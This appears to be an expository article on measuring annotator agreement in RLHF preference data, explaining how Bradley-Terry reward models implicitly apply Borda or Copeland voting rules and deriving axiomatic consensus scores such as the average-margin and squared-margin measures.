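# Measuring consensus in human preference data for AI alignment

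## Preference data and the idea of a coherent target

Preference data are records of people's choices between different responses to the same request. Developers use them to train large language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for teaching qualities, such as tone or tact, that people recognize easily but struggle to write down as rules. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one of several stages that follow a model's initial training on text, and some of the preferences come from language models instead of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that academic work finds these synthetic preferences roughly comparable to human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

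Training on preference data usually treats all the choices as pointing to one shared target, though they may not. Annotators (the people who compare or rate responses for a training dataset) can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the two responses were equally good, or because they want different things from a model. A coherent target is one that the preferences jointly support and that a developer could train a single model towards. The term has at least five senses, and a dataset can have a coherent target in one sense but not in another.

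### From choices to a trained model

To collect preference data, developers have one or more models write responses to a prompt, and annotators judge the responses. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes one early project that collected rankings of a group of responses, another that asked for scores from 1 to 5 on six or more responses and then a full ranking, and a third that asked annotators to choose between two. Whichever format they use, developers commonly reduce the judgments to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, and discard the strength of each preference. Lambert reports that Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

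*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses a typical protocol. Its 16 annotators compared pairs of reports and picked one from each pair, with no option to declare a tie. At least three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. With three annotators, a two-to-one split therefore produces the same training example as a unanimous vote.

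The instructions given to annotators also affect what their agreement shows. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India judged responses by their own opinions. Many projects instead give annotators an external rubric. Agreement in those projects partly reflects a shared reading of the rubric, so it is weaker evidence that people want the same thing.

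The second step fits a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(y) is the score of response y to a given prompt, then the chance that an annotator prefers y to another response z is

P(y preferred to z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The predicted probability that an annotator chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each response an even chance. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))), which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative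 to the rejected one's. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, so it can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

In the third step the developer trains the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model from before this step. In the ideal case the solution multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(β·r(y)) and rescales, where r(y) is the response's reward and a larger β gives reward more weight relative to the penalty. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer y to z, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.69, and the old model produced both equally often. With β =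 1 the new model produces y twice as often as z. With β = 10 it produces y about a thousand times as often. Training can thus turn a modest majority among annotators into near-certainty in the model's output, amplifying any mistake in how their preferences were combined.

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for who is choosing, so it can represent disagreement only as random variation around one set of scores. Halpern and colleagues observe that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. The fitting procedure returns scores even if annotators hold lasting, opposed views, so a reward model that trains without trouble is no evidence that a shared target exists. Under ideal conditions, the fitted scores order responses by Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

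### Two lines of research

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to RLHF, which they treat as an implicit voting rule. The survey by Halpern and colleagues collects their results on which voting rule RLHF resembles, where that rule fails and what could replace it.

The other line of work measures how far a group agrees. In 2006 Bosch completed a doctoral thesis, *Characterizations on voting rules and consensus measures*, at Tilburg University. Alcalde–Unzu and Vorsatz (2012), in *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*, credit Bosch with first defining a consensus measure as a function that maps the rankings of everyone in a group to a number between 0 and 1. Kemeny and Kendall had already worked out how to compare two rankings, and Hays had averaged Kendall's measure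 over all pairs of people. Bosch and his successors added the axiomatic method of stating the properties that a measure ought to have, then proving which measures have them. They wrote about groups of people and abstract objects, not language models, but their starting point carries over directly.

The starting point is the preference profile, the list of all annotators' rankings of the same set of responses. Real datasets seldom contain one because most annotators see only a few of the possible pairs. It is still the right basis for definitions because it contains everything that comparisons could reveal. The notation *abc* means the ranking that puts a first, b second and c last. Four further definitions build on the profile.

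- The **majority margin** of a over b is the share of annotators who prefer a to b, minus the share who prefer b to a. It runs from −1 to 1.
- A **majority winner** is a response that a majority prefers to each other response. Social choice theorists call it a Condorcet winner.
- A **majority cycle** occurs when a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. Longer cycles are possible too.
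- The **swap distance** between two rankings is the number of pairs of responses that they order differently. Between *abc* and *acb* it is 1, and between *abc* and *cba* it is 3, the most that three responses allow.

Five small profiles, each with six annotators and three responses, show how these quantities can come apart.

| Profile | Rankings | Margin of a over b | Margin of b over c | Margin of a over c | Majority winner |
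|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONE DISSENTER | 5 *abc*, 1 *cba* | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | a |
| TWO DISSENTERS | 4 *abc*, 2 *cba* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | a |
| CYCLE | 2 *abc*, 2 *bca*, 2 *cab* | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | none |
| TWO CAMPS | 3 *abc*, 3 *cba* | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| ALL ORDERS | each of the six rankings once | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

CYCLE is an example of Condorcet's paradox. Every annotator has a consistent ranking, yet four of the six prefer a to b, four prefer b to c, and four prefer c to a. The margins are the same size as in TWO DISSENTERS, but one has the opposite direction.

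The last two profiles are small versions of two reference cases in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023). In TWO CAMPS, the population is split evenly between one ranking and its reverse. In ALL ORDERS, every possible ranking is equally common. Every pairwise margin is zero in both, but the whole rankings differ. Two annotators in TWO CAMPS agree on every pair or on none, whereas each annotator in ALL ORDERS has two colleagues at swap distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3. A dataset that records the share of choices on each pair, without linking each annotator's choices, would be identical for both populations.

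### Five senses of a coherent target

People use "consensus" to mean either general agreement or the view of the majority, as Martínez-Panero notes in *Consensus Perspectives*. The phrase "collectively prefer" is ambiguous in the same way when applied to annotators, so it helps to separate the possible meanings before measuring anything.

| Sense | What must hold | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Near-unanimity | Nearly everyone has the same ranking | Agreement scores |
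| 2. Shared scoring plus noise | One set of scores accounts for the choices, and the remaining disagreement is random | Fit to the scores, repeated questions to the same annotators, and an option to choose neither response |
| 3. Majorities without a cycle | The majority preferences never run in a circle | A search for majority cycles |
| 4. Majority winner | One response beats each of the others | The signs of that response's margins |
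| 5. Wide acceptability | Nearly everyone finds some one response good enough | Yes-or-no votes on each response |

**Near-unanimity** is the most demanding in everyday terms, and only ONE DISSENTER comes close to it among the five profiles. If more than half of the annotators hold exactly the same ranking, the majority preference on every pair matches that ranking, so there is no cycle and the top response in that ranking is the majority winner. Similar rankings don't guarantee this. For example, if annotators rank 100 responses, agree completely about the lower 97, and divide over the top three as in CYCLE, any two of them disagree on at most 2 of the 4,950 pairs, but there is still no majority winner. Annotators can therefore have an agreement score close to 1 and still disagree about the responses that matter most.

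The Bradley-Terry model assumes **a shared scoring plus noise**, an idea much older than machine learning. Drawing on an analysis by Grofman and Feld, Martínez-Panero traces it to the view of Rousseau and Condorcet that there is a common good, that citizens sometimes misjudge it, and that a vote is the most reliable way to find it. For preference data, this sense of consensus has two parts, which need separate evidence.

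The Bradley-Terry model constrains the sizes of the majorities because odds multiply. If annotators favour a over b by two to one and b over c by two to one, they should favour a over c by four to one, or 80%. In TWO DISSENTERS they favour a over c by only two to one, or 67%, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the profile exactly. Chance could easily produce that gap with six annotators, but the same proportions among six thousand would be strong evidence against a shared scoring.

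The second part is whether the leftover disagreement is noise, which a good fit does not settle. TWO CAMPS fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with equal scores for all three responses. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove more generally that anonymous forced choices cannot show whether disagreement is noise. An even split could come from identical people who answer at random, from two firm and opposed camps, or from people who have no strict preference and pick a side only because the form requires one. Researchers can distinguish these populations by asking the same annotator twice and letting annotators decline to choose, but not by collecting more data of the same kind.

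A single annotator's judgments can be quite noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result suggests that not every disagreement between two annotators reflects a difference in values.

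**Majorities without a cycle** is a weaker condition that depends on the direction of each majority but not its size. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no pair is tied, scores that rank the majority's choice higher in every pair exist exactly when there is no majority cycle. TWO DISSENTERS meets this condition, but CYCLE does not. A reward model needs at least this condition, because with a cycle, any scores it assigns must contradict at least one majority.

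A shared scoring without ties always meets this condition, because the response with the higher score wins more than half of the choices and scores cannot form a cycle. This holds for the population as a whole, but a small sample of annotators can still show a cycle by chance.

If majority preferences contain no ties or cycles, they rank the responses, and the top response is a **majority winner**, meaning that it beats each of the others. With four or more responses, there can be a majority winner even if some of the other responses form a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, majorities of 53%, 52% and 51% prefer the fourth response to the first, second and third respectively, while those three form a cycle. Such data contain a target if a developer needs only the best response. But RLHF needs a score for every response, and no set of scores can agree with every majority in a cycle.

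None of these last three senses requires near-unanimity. TWO DISSENTERS has a majority winner and no cycle, although a third of its annotators hold the exact reverse of the majority's ranking. A shared scoring is compatible with even more disagreement. If the scores are so close that the better response wins 51% of the choices in neighbouring pairs, the target is perfectly coherent in the second sense, but the choices look almost as scattered as in ALL ORDERS.

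Rankings cannot establish **wide acceptability**, because they do not show which responses an annotator considers good enough. In TWO CAMPS, if all six annotators would accept either of their top two responses, then b is acceptable to everyone, although it is nobody's first choice. If each would accept only their first choice, three annotators reject a, the other three reject c, and all six reject b. The rankings and margins are the same in both cases. Six annotators with the same ranking might also find all three responses useless. To detect this kind of target, developers need to ask annotators separately about each response whether it is acceptable. Social choice theorists study such answers as approval elections, and *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) develops measures specifically for them.

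## What a reward model learns when annotators disagree

When annotators disagree, the scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century, even though the developer never chose that rule.

### Bradley-Terry training and the Borda rule

The Borda rule, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, ranks responses by their Borda scores. If a developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order.

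The proof takes a few lines. Fix a prompt. Let q(z) be the probability that data collection draws response z, and let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the Bradley-Terry choice probability for a score difference of t. The Borda score of y is

B(y) = Σ_z q(z) P(y, z),

where a response wins half of any comparisons with itself.

1. Training minimizes the average penalty, −Σ_y Σ_z q(y) q(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).
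2. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each score r(y) is zero, which gives B(y) = Σ_z q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).
3. The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises whenever r(y) rises. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Step 2 also shows that the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate, though they may not reproduce the result of any particular comparison. Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate identity to Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the theorem for RLHF.

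*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example of the effect. Two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red has the highest Borda score although a majority ranks blue first. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these comparisons gives a model in which about 58% of people prefer red to blue, when in fact 40% do.

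Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions. Most prompts come with only a few responses, often two, and with two responses the Borda rule and majority rule give the same result. The two rules can still give different results when the model generalizes, because it has to score features such as length or politeness across many prompts. Generalization can also produce worse results than the Borda rule, which never scores a response below another that every annotator likes less. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can make this error.

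### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. This follows from the proof because, after the vote, P(y, z) is either 1 or 0, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of contests it wins. In the colour example, blue wins both of its contests, red wins one and green wins none. The same preferences now produce a different winner because of a preprocessing step that a developer might regard as routine cleaning.

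The Copeland rule has the advantage of always ranking a majority winner first, but it discards the size of each majority. If the majorities contain no cycle, the penalty also keeps falling as the scores move further apart, so the data don't limit the gap between two responses that divided the annotators almost evenly. In CYCLE, each of the three responses wins one contest, so all three tie.

Some theorists see less of a problem here. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities, and picks the majority winner, if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one label per pair, the recorded majority is one person's opinion, so the guarantee applies to the recorded choices and does not show whether a second annotator would have agreed.

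### How policy training enlarges small gaps

In the ideal case described earlier, policy training raises the annotators' preference odds between two responses to the power β, the weight on reward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical settings at the equivalent of β between 10 and 100. If the old model produced both responses equally often, a response preferred by just 51% of annotators would make up 60% of outputs at β = 10 and 98% at β = 100.

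Sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score, instead of training a policy, has a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats both methods as ways of shifting probability towards high-reward responses. Either method makes a trait more common if it is overrepresented among those responses.

Whether amplifying the majority's preferences is harmful depends on why people disagree. If they share one view and sometimes misjudge, amplification removes their mistakes, much as a vote would. Slocum and colleagues suggest this is one reason their method, which keeps more of the minority's preferences, performs worse at its most proportional settings. They trained on a dataset with 37% disagreement between raters, much of which researchers attribute to random noise. If people have lasting differences, amplification removes a minority's preferences from the output.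 It can also remove harmless variety. When people have no strong preference between two synonyms, a tiny difference in score is enough to make the trained model almost always use one.

### Winners that no group strongly wants

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Borda winner is nobody's strong favourite. Three equally large groups judge short, medium and long summaries. Group A strongly wants long summaries, group B strongly wants short ones, and group C slightly prefers medium. The table shows each group's reward for each length and the Borda scores calculated from those rewards, assuming each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

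| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. Their Borda lead is half a percentage point, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.013 in the fitted scores. If the old model wrote all three lengths equally often, policy training would raise the share of medium summaries from 33% to 36% with β = 10, or to 64% with β = 100.

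Majority labels would not help, because medium also wins the majority vote, by the same small margin. The problem is that a choice between two summaries shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Groups A and B each lose 3 points when they get medium instead of their favourite, and group C gains 1.

Shirali and colleagues call this outcome "mediocrity promotion", but their example does not prove that medium is the wrong choice. The average assumes that one group's 4 points are on the same scale as another group's 1, which choices between responses don't directly show. Medium is also the only length that no group scores at zero. A developer could reasonably choose it for that reason, but should preferably know first that two-thirds of the annotators strongly wanted something else.

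### Winners that depend on which alternatives appear

The Borda score measures success against the alternatives in the dataset, so changing those alternatives can change the winner. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups judge three responses. One group strongly favours the first response and the other the second, and the first does slightly better against the third than the second does. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, the second has the highest Borda score, but at 4% the first does. The groups' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not remove the difference.

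Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real survey, in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned toward neither party or refused to say (7%). They estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often its members chose it, then calculated what pairwise comparisons would show.

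When every answer was equally likely to appear as an alternative, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely", the top answer among Republicans, had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed the Borda winner. A developer might easily introduce a shift of that size by generating responses with a different model.

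This example shows that the effect can happen, but not how often it does. The respondents described their own plans and didn't compare answers in pairs, so the comparisons come from a model of choice. The researchers chose the question because it shows the effect. They report that the Borda and average-reward rankings agreed for most of the survey questions they examined. They suggest that the political groups often answered so similarly that one shared set of rewards would have been adequate. The choice of rule seems to matter most for prompts that divide people, so it is important to know how common those prompts are.

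### How often annotators disagree, and why

Studying what a reward model learns when annotators disagree requires several people's separate judgments of the same pair, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) found few datasets that keep them. Some assign each conversation to one person, and others publish only combined scores. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained and released the individual judgments behind two well-known datasets previously public only in combined form.

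MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, and they could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each. The annotators scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores, treating a gap of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one.

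Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone's preference was slight or a tie. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. They also measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The standard release of HelpSteer2 contains less disagreement than these figures indicate because its creators removed the samples with high disagreement.

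A pair counts as diverging if even one annotator dissents. If each of four annotators independently had a 12% chance of picking the less popular response, about 40% of pairs would contain a disagreement. A rate of 39% could therefore come from a population that mostly agrees but makes occasional mistakes, or from one that is deeply split.

The researchers read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. To test whether they applied the list consistently, three of the researchers labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset and reached moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

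| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail or explanation to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |
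| Refuse vs. refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | How to handle a safety concern | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | How to respond when the model may be unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, as in the summaries example. The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably there because its prompts rarely invite refusals, whereas MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset designed to test harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement in both datasets comes from differences in individual taste, not annotators' errors.

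The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses. They did not ask the annotators for their reasons or repeat any questions, so they could not distinguish firm preferences from near-indifference. The table does show that errors are a minority of the causes, so a developer can't assume that the dissenting annotator overlooked a mistake.

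### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models reflect these divisions. They trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label separately. For each held-out pair, they recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. An even split among annotators should produce a value near 0.5, and strong agreement a value near 1.

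| Type of test pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strongly diverging | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

An agreed preference is one where no annotator rejected the majority's choice. In a strongly diverging pair, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better. On MultiPref, the models were about as decisive when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, and slightly more decisive when the disagreement was strong. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less decisive about diverging pairs, by at most 0.04. Each row covers between 69 and 298 pairs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

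Training on every label made the models less decisive about both the pairs annotators agreed on and the pairs that divided them. Those labels distinguish a two-to-two split from a unanimous vote, so in principle a model could learn from them which pairs divide people. But for new pairs it must predict this from the text, and a single score per response limits how it can represent disagreement. It can represent a divided pair only by giving both responses nearly equal scores, which is also how it would represent two responses that everyone found equally good.

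The researchers also tested how well a small score gap identifies a diverging pair, measured as the chance that a diverging pair has a smaller gap than an agreed one. Guessing would give 0.5. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and the one trained on all labels scored 0.44. Two larger reward models also did no better than guessing. Skywork (27 billion parameters) scored 0.49, and Nemotron (70 billion) scored 0.40, so Nemotron usually gave diverging pairs the larger gaps. All four models chose the annotators' preferred response in 64% to 66% of cases, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response were better at finding diverging pairs.

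Using a language model as the judge instead of a reward model did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues used a standard prompt that lets the judge declare a tie. In MultiPref, the judge still chose a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators diverged and 73% of pairs where they agreed. In HelpSteer2, it did so less often, in 57% and 65% of pairs respectively. Developers who use such judges to produce synthetic preferences therefore risk labeling a clear winner where people disagree, before any reward model is trained on the data.

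### When Borda is a reasonable compromise

A defender of current practice could accept all of this and reply that any method has to combine conflicting preferences somehow, and that the Borda rule is a reasonable way to do so. It ranks responses higher if they do fairly well against all the alternatives, and lower if they attract both strong support and strong opposition. Broad acceptability is a sensible aim for an assistant that serves many people with one model.

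The defence works best when annotators share one set of scores and differ only by noise, because the Borda order is then the true order, whichever alternatives the developer samples. It also works reasonably well when annotators' preferences differ but are about equally strong, and the sampled responses fairly represent the realistic options. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, with one comparison per annotator, every rule falls well short of the best average reward in the worst case. The Borda rule's guarantee is weaker than the best possible one, which Nash methods achieve by working directly with the comparisons.

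Critics usually say the Borda rule produces bland results. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says it smooths over sharp disagreement and warns that it can underweight an intense majority preference in favour of a widely acceptable second choice. But Borda does not reliably find compromises either. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which it passes over a compromise candidate that would serve users better.

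The Borda rule also fails to protect people with strong objections. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The offensive response wins 56% of comparisons, because a strong objection counts for no more than a firm preference. With β = 10, policy training would raise that response's share of the output to about 92%. When a prompt has only two responses, the Borda rule is the same as majority rule, so its reputation for compromise does not apply.

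Adding a near-duplicate response can also change which response wins. Suppose the five people in the colour example also judge a second shade of blue, which all of them rank just below the first. Red now wins 9 comparisons and the original blue wins 11, so the winner changes from red to blue even though nobody has changed their opinion of either. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this can easily happen in preference data. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer must decide which responses count as similar.

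Even where the Borda rule gives a defensible answer, different kinds of disagreement can produce the same scores. In CYCLE, TWO CAMPS and ALL ORDERS, every response has a Borda score of 50%, so the reward model scores all three responses equally. Policy training then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so the mix of responses that users see comes from the earlier model rather than from the annotators' preferences.

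## Scoring agreement: the axioms and the measures they single out

A reward model's scores show which responses do well on average, not how far annotators agree. An agreement score measures agreement directly by turning a preference profile into a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for more similar rankings. Many formulas do this, so Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz stated properties that a score ought to have and proved which formulas have all of them. Their theorems lead to two simple scores, the average majority margin and the average squared margin, both of which ignore the direction of each majority. The theorems also imply that no score of this type can detect a majority cycle or distinguish two opposed camps from a general scatter of opinion.

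### Four basic axioms

Two of the axioms concern relabelling. The other two concern what happens when one annotator swaps two adjacent responses in their ranking, which reverses their preference between those two responses and leaves their other preferences unchanged.

- **Anonymity.** It does not matter who holds which ranking. In ONE DISSENTER, the score is the same whichever of the six annotators dissents.
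- **Neutrality.** It does not matter which response is which. If everyone in ONE DISSENTER exchanged a and c, so that five held *cba* and one held *abc*, the score would stay the same.
- **Monotonicity.** Suppose annotators agree on every pair but one, and someone switches to the side that most of the others already take on that pair. The score must then rise. If four annotators hold *abc* and two hold *bac*, it rises when one of the two switches to *abc*.
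- **Independence.** The effect of a swap depends only on people's opinions about the swapped pair. In both TWO DISSENTERS and CYCLE, four annotators prefer a to b. If one holder of *abc* switches to *bac*, the pair is tied, and the score must change by the same amount in both profiles.

Independence does the most to narrow down the possible measures, but it excludes any score that penalizes cycles. In CYCLE, the switch breaks the majority cycle because a no longer beats b. TWO DISSENTERS had no cycle to break, so a score that penalized cycles would have to treat the two switches differently, which independence rules out. *The Measurement of Consensus* (2008), an earlier version of the paper, calls this axiom "independence of irrelevant pairs" and models it on a condition that Kenneth Arrow had proposed for voting rules.

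### What the four axioms imply

Theorem 1 states that a score satisfies all four axioms exactly when it has the form

score = (1/K) Σ w(|m(x, y)|),

where the sum runs over all K pairs of responses, m(x, y) is the majority margin, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the size of the margin. The weights may differ between groups of different sizes. With six annotators the absolute margin can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so choosing a score means choosing four increasing numbers.

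The proof turns an arbitrary profile into a unanimous one and keeps track of the score along the way.

1. A series of adjacent swaps can bring every annotator to the same ranking.
2. By anonymity, independence and neutrality, the effect of moving x above y in one ranking depends only on how many other annotators already have x above y.
3. Undoing a swap undoes its effect. It follows that the total effect for a pair is the same whether everyone ends up with x above y or with y above x, because the extra swaps on the longer route cancel out. Only the size of the original margin matters.
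4. Adding up the pairs gives the profile's shortfall from unanimity. Monotonicity ensures that larger margins get larger weights.

In each of the five profiles, all three pairs have the same absolute margin. TWO DISSENTERS and CYCLE therefore both score w(1/3), and TWO CAMPS and ALL ORDERS both score w(0), the lowest possible value. No choice of weights can break these ties. The formula omits the direction of each majority, which determines whether the majorities form a cycle. It also omits which choices came from the same person, so it can't distinguish two opposing camps from scattered preferences.

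Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz acknowledge that camps and scatter tie, and see arguments for ranking either one higher. TWO CAMPS could deserve the higher score because each half is united, or the lower one because a polarized group is more prone to conflict. Faliszewski and colleagues note that one group of researchers used 1 minus the average-margin score to measure diversity and another used it to measure polarization. They argue that it measures only disagreement.

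### Comparisons that need no choice of weights

Some profiles can be ranked without choosing the weights. If, for every threshold, the share of pairs whose absolute margin exceeds it is at least as large in profile A as in profile B, and is larger for some threshold, then A scores higher whatever the weights. Economists use the same test, called first-order stochastic dominance, to compare gambles. If one gamble is at least as likely as another to pay more than any given sum, and is more likely to for some sum, everyone who likes money should prefer it.

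By this test, ONE DISSENTER has more agreement than TWO DISSENTERS. The test cannot rank ONE DISSENTER against a sixth profile, in which two annotators hold *abc*, one holds *acb* and three hold *bac*. These annotators split evenly on a against b, favour b over c by five to one, and all prefer a to c. The sixth profile therefore has one tied pair and one unanimous pair, while ONE DISSENTER has neither. Which of the two has more agreement depends on the weights.

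The test is useful for preference data because it can sometimes show which of two datasets has more agreement without requiring the developer to defend a particular score. The developer can report that one dataset has more agreement if it dominates the other and both have the same number of annotators per pair.

### Three more axioms and one free parameter

A measure can satisfy all four axioms and still rate a unanimous group of five below a badly divided group of six, or give every profile a value between 0.99 and 1. Alcalde–Unzu and Vorsatz point out that the effect of a swap could even depend on whether the size of the majority is prime. They add three axioms to exclude such cases.

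**Replication invariance** means that copying the whole group leaves the score unchanged, so ONE DISSENTER scores the same as fifty holders of *abc* and ten of *cba*. It includes anonymity as a special case. **Full range** means that some profile scores 0 and another scores 1. **Concordance** concerns three annotators who join the majority on a pair, one after another. The change in gain from the first switch to the second must equal the change from the second to the third, so the gains can grow, shrink or stay constant.

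A quantity whose steps change at a steady rate follows a quadratic curve. Theorem 2 states that the remaining scores are exactly those with

w(m) = (4γ − 1)m + (2 − 4γ)m²,

where m is now the absolute margin and γ is a number from 1/4 to 3/4. The curve runs from 0 for a tied pair to 1 for a unanimous one, and its only freedom is how far it bends in between. At m = 1/2 it equals γ, so γ is the score of four annotators who split three to one on every pair. Outside the permitted range the curve would slope downwards somewhere, and a larger majority would count as less agreement.

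### The average-margin and squared-margin scores

Two values of γ give especially simple formulas. With γ = 1/2, the squared term disappears, leaving the **average-margin score**, the mean of |m| over all pairs. With γ = 1/4, only the squared term remains, which gives the **squared-margin score**, the mean of m².

Four annotators comparing two responses are enough to show which axiom leads to which score. Suppose they start out split two against two, and then two people on the same side switch, one after the other. The score is 0 at two against two, γ at three against one, and 1 at four against none.

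*Strong independence* requires every switch to the majority side to add the same amount, however large the majority already is, so the two steps must be equal and γ = 1/2. *Proportionality* requires a switch to add an amount proportional to the lead among the other annotators. The other three are split two to one at the first switch (a lead of one) and unanimous at the second (a lead of three), so the second step must be three times the first and γ = 1/4. Theorems 3 and 4 prove that either axiom can replace independence and concordance, and that each gives exactly one score when combined with neutrality, monotonicity, replication invariance and full range.

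| Profile | Average-margin (γ = 1/2) | Squared-margin (γ = 1/4) | Other extreme (γ = 3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONE DISSENTER | 2/3 | 4/9 | 8/9 |
| TWO DISSENTERS | 1/3 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| CYCLE | 1/3 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| TWO CAMPS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALL ORDERS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
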